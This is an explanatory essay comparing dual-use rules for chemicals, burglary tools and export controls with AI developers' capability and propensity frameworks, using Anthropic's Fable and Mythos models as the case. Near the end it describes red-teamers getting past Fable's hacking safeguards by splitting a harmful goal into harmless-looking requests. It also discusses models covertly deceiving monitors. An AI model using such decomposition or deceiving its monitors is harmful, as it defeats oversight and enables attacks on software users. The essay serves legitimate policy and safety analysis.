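Like chlorine or a crowbar, an AI assistant that helps anyone who asks is dangerous mainly when the person using it means harm. Philosophers can leave open whether a locksmith and a burglar have the same capability, but lawmakers have to specify what people may own, carry or export. They must decide whether to base those rules on what a thing is made of, what someone could do with it, or what its owner intends.

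### Chlorine and crowbars

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, classifies chemicals mainly by their intended purpose. Article II defines a toxic chemical as one whose chemical action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Any such chemical, or ingredient used to make one, is a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack. Chlorine that a waterworks keeps to disinfect drinking water is therefore not a chemical weapon, but it would be if an army intended to release it over a village.

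The condition about quantities makes the rule easier to enforce, because inspectors can weigh a stockpile even though they can't see what its owner intends. Suppose a waterworks uses two tonnes of chlorine a week. Eight tonnes would be a believable month's supply, but 400 tonnes would last nearly four years, and inspectors would reasonably want another explanation.

The treaty also lists chemicals by name or molecular structure, which amounts to a rule by physical basis. Sarin and mustard gas are on the strictest list, and a country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the chemicals on it, even for permitted purposes. The lists determine what governments must declare and what inspectors check, but not what counts as a weapon. Chlorine isn't on any of them, and neither were the Novichok nerve agents when attackers used one in Salisbury in 2018. A ban based only on the lists would have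 missed both, but the definition by purpose covered them.

English law treats burglars' tools in a similar way. Under section 25 of the Theft Act 1968, a person commits an offence if, away from home, he has with him any article for use in a burglary or theft. A locksmith and a burglar could carry identical picks, and only the burglar would be guilty. The prosecution has to prove what the defendant meant to do with the article, but if someone made or adapted it for burglary or theft, having it counts as evidence that he meant to use it that way. A screwdriver he has filed down to fit one kind of window catch is therefore stronger evidence against him than an ordinary screwdriver.

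The offence covers articles, not skills, which people cannot leave at home. Someone with twenty years' practice at picking locks commits no offence by going out, and a law that punished people for having that skill would also punish locksmiths.

### Why a regulator may go by possible use

The European Union's Regulation 2021/821 controls exports of "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technology that people can use for both civil and military purposes. A company needs a licence to export anything on the regulation's main list from the EU, whatever the buyer wants it for. The list includes corrosion-resistant pumps and valves that could be used in a pesticide factory or a nerve gas plant. Its definition of technology can include technical assistance such as training, skills or working knowledge, so these controls, unlike section 25, can apply to know-how.

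A rule based on what an item could be used for suits a regulator who can't observe buyers' intentions. An official can measure a valve, but a buyer who wants it for making nerve gas will say he wants to make pesticide. An honest buyer may also change his mind later or sell the valve to someone else.

These controls also burden legitimate buyers. Suppose 1,000 foreign firms order a listed pump in a year and two of them plan to make weapons. The authorities investigate every order, and their checks catch 90 per cent of the dangerous buyers but wrongly flag 5 per cent of the honest ones. They would flag about 52 firms, of which 50 would be honest, and the other 948 honest firms would still have had to wait for a licence. That burden may be justified to keep nerve gas away from two buyers, but people would not accept it for crowbars.

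In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, added some hacking technology to its shared control list. Computer security researchers complained that they might need a licence to tell a foreign company about a flaw in its own software. In 2017 the group exempted technology that people share to disclose flaws or respond to attacks, and the EU adopted the exemption. Whether someone needs a licence to send the same technical description of a flaw can now depend on why they are sending it.

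In the EU's system, whether an exporter has to apply for a licence depends largely on what the item could be used for. When officials decide whether to grant the licence, they also consider what the buyer intends to do and whether someone might divert the goods. An item that isn't on the list can still need a licence if officials tell the exporter that it may be intended for chemical weapons.

### Capabilities and propensities in rules for AI

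AI developers have written rules of their own. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with safety frameworks by November 2025. These frameworks describe the tests and precautions the companies intend to adopt as their models become more capable.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) applies one such framework to two AI models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, behaviour and risks. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain a weapon and use it to cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as reaching CB-1 but not CB-2.

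These rules concern possible use, because a model can reach CB-1 even if nobody ever asks it for a weapon. They also concern what people can do with a model, which Harding and Sharadin distinguish from what the model can do. An inexperienced programmer may be able to write malware with a model's help even if the model couldn't write it alone. An explanation of a laboratory technique might greatly help a student but not a virologist. On the scale that Anthropic's outside experts used, a score of 0 means the model offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search, so a model's score could fall if better textbooks appeared, even if the model didn't change.

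In cybersecurity, Anthropic's lower tier covers models that give meaningful help with known attack methods but still need people to run a large operation. The higher tier covers models that can carry out a whole operation alone and develop new methods. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier but says it is approaching the higher one.

Anthropic treats propensities separately from abilities when it assesses the risk that a model will act against its developers' wishes. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that their known bad tendencies should do little harm. The first argument could hold for a model that tried to deceive its monitors but always got caught, and the second for one that could deceive them but never tried. On one test of covert action, Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic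 thinks the first argument is about as strong as before, partly because it now uses a better model as a monitor.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in 2025, also makes this distinction, and its safety chapter lists capabilities and propensities separately as sources of risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but it can help a developer show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. The capabilities include attacking computer systems and evading human oversight, while the propensities include tendencies to use capabilities in harmful ways and to collude with other AI systems. The code also lists circumstances that affect risk, such as which tools a model has and how easily someone could remove its safeguards. Romero and colleagues cite the code as a reason for measuring propensities, a term they consider less loaded than "alignment".

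The safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the AI Act identifies partly by how much computation was used to train them. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Like the treaty's lists of chemicals, this threshold is based on something officials can measure, and it is used to select models for closer examination. Two models trained with the same amount of computation could still differ greatly in what they can do.

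### Whether the Mythos models learned hacking separately

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said it hadn't explicitly trained the model to find and exploit security flaws. It said these skills had followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at fixing flaws. This suggests that the model's ability to attack computers didn't come from a distinct part of its training that a developer could leave out. However, this is a developer's description of its own training, and "explicitly" doesn't rule out indirect training, since ordinary practice at debugging is also practice at finding flaws.

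Tests of Mythos 5.1 show that offensive skill can vary between models that are similarly good at finding flaws. In one, Anthropic asked models to find a flaw in open-source software and develop it into an attack. Mythos 5.1 made at least some progress, such as causing a crash, in 78.7 per cent of trials, and Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, in 79.4 per cent. But Mythos 5.1 achieved the most serious kind of attack on 17 targets and Opus 5 on 4. In another test, which started from known crashes in Firefox, Mythos 5.1 produced a working attack in 98 per cent of trials and Opus 5 in 52.4 per cent.

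Finding a flaw and exploiting it are therefore different skills in the sense that someone could have one without the other. This doesn't show that Anthropic trained them separately. Building an attack is a longer and harder task than causing a crash, so a model that is better at long technical tasks in general would probably show its advantage first in building attacks. Exploitation is also useful to defenders, who may write an attack to prove that a flaw is serious enough to fix.

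Anthropic has also tried to reduce a model's offensive skills separately from its other abilities. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5* includes a headline about an earlier model, Opus 4.7, that quotes the company as saying, "We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". The headline doesn't show how far the company succeeded. For the later models, Anthropic has relied heavily on controlling access.

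### One model in two products

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, have identical parameters. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Fable is generally available, while Mythos is limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their predecessors in June.

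Fable's safeguards against hacking work in two stages. A small program monitors the model's internal activity and flags any exchange that seems to be about cybersecurity. A separate language model then helps decide whether to block it. If the safeguards block a request, an older and less capable model, Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Because Opus 4.8 consistently took over in Anthropic's hacking tests, the company concludes that Fable performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on such tasks. Anthropic reports hacking results only for Mythos, which it tested with the safeguards off.

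Fable's safeguards combine the approaches that lawmakers have used. Anthropic lets everyone use Fable to look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write. It blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches users, because attackers are more likely to need them than defenders, who usually have the source code of the software they protect. This rule is based on probable use, and Anthropic accepts that it will sometimes block people with innocent reasons. More generally, Anthropic says it has chosen a wide safety margin and expects Fable to block some harmless work.

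Access to Mythos depends more on what applicants intend to do with it, which Anthropic can only judge indirectly, by vetting the people and organisations that apply. A third product, Claude Security, is available to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers but limits what they can do. It uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code and suggest repairs for a person to review, so customers benefit from the model's skill at finding flaws without getting direct access to it.

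A user can also hide a harmful goal by asking for one harmless piece at a time. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack Fable's safeguards, sent more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective. In ten sessions, the testers instead asked for things that Anthropic allows, such as repairs, tests of those repairs and explanations of a type of flaw. Four of these sessions produced a working attack, but only with the help of a less capable model. In three of them, that model assembled the attack from what Fable had written, and in the fourth it wrote the part that aimed the attack at its target.

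### Where a model ends

Whether Fable and Mythos have the same capabilities depends on whether the safeguards are part of the model. Harding and Sharadin offer a rule for deciding this, which they call the fixed point perspective. Whatever stays constant across all evaluations of a model counts as part of it, and whatever varies is a condition of the test. For example, they treat the program that divides text into pieces for a language model as a condition, even though the model was trained with it, because researchers sometimes change it and get better results. They compare it to the lighting in a room where someone is inspecting a vase.

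Anthropic ran some tests with the safeguards on and others with them off, but the parameters stayed the same. Fable and Mythos are therefore one model with one set of capabilities under the fixed point rule. Those capabilities include hacking, since the parameters would produce working attacks if nothing intervened. If Anthropic had instead removed a block of parameters, as in the modular pretraining experiments, there would be two models, which could have different capabilities.

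The two products still differ in what users can get the model to do, because Fable's users can reword a request but can't switch off the safeguards. Suppose a locksmith sends his apprentice whenever a customer can't prove that she lives at the address. The locksmith is as skilled as ever, but a burglar who calls gets only the apprentice. Similarly, someone who asks Fable for an attack usually gets only what Opus 4.8 can offer.

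The fixed point rule depends on which evaluations count. A bank that can buy only Fable will run all its tests with the safeguards on. If only those tests count, the safeguards and Opus 4.8 are part of the model, and the bank can correctly say that this larger system is worse at hacking than Mythos. More strangely, if Anthropic had never tested the parameters without the safeguards, the safeguards would be part of the model for everyone, and the model would seem to lack an ability only because nobody had run the test. Harding and Sharadin think the model's boundary is largely a convention, to be settled by what is useful for evaluation, so they could accept that the bank and Anthropic draw it in different places.

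How a regulator classifies a model should depend on the danger the rule addresses. Someone who stole the parameters would get the model without its safeguards, so a rule about theft should treat Fable and Mythos alike. A rule about what the public can do with a chatbot should treat them differently and take into account how often people get past the safeguards.

The fixed point rule also affects how to read Anthropic's evidence about biological weapons. Several of the scores came from an earlier version of the model that had not been trained to refuse. That version had different parameters, so it counts as a different model, and its scores are only indirect evidence of what Mythos 5.1 can do. The earlier version also refused some of the tasks, even without that training.

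Propensities depend on the boundary too. When Anthropic gave the shared model harmful requests with no standing instructions, 5.33 per cent of its answers helped with the harm. With the instructions that Anthropic uses on its own website, the figure was 0.47 per cent. The parameters were the same, so a statement about how readily "the model" helps with harm needs to specify the instructions. The switch to another model can also make a product's behaviour slightly worse. When Anthropic tested Fable with all its safeguards on, some scores for misbehaviour rose a little because the older models that took over were less well aligned, though also less able to do harm.
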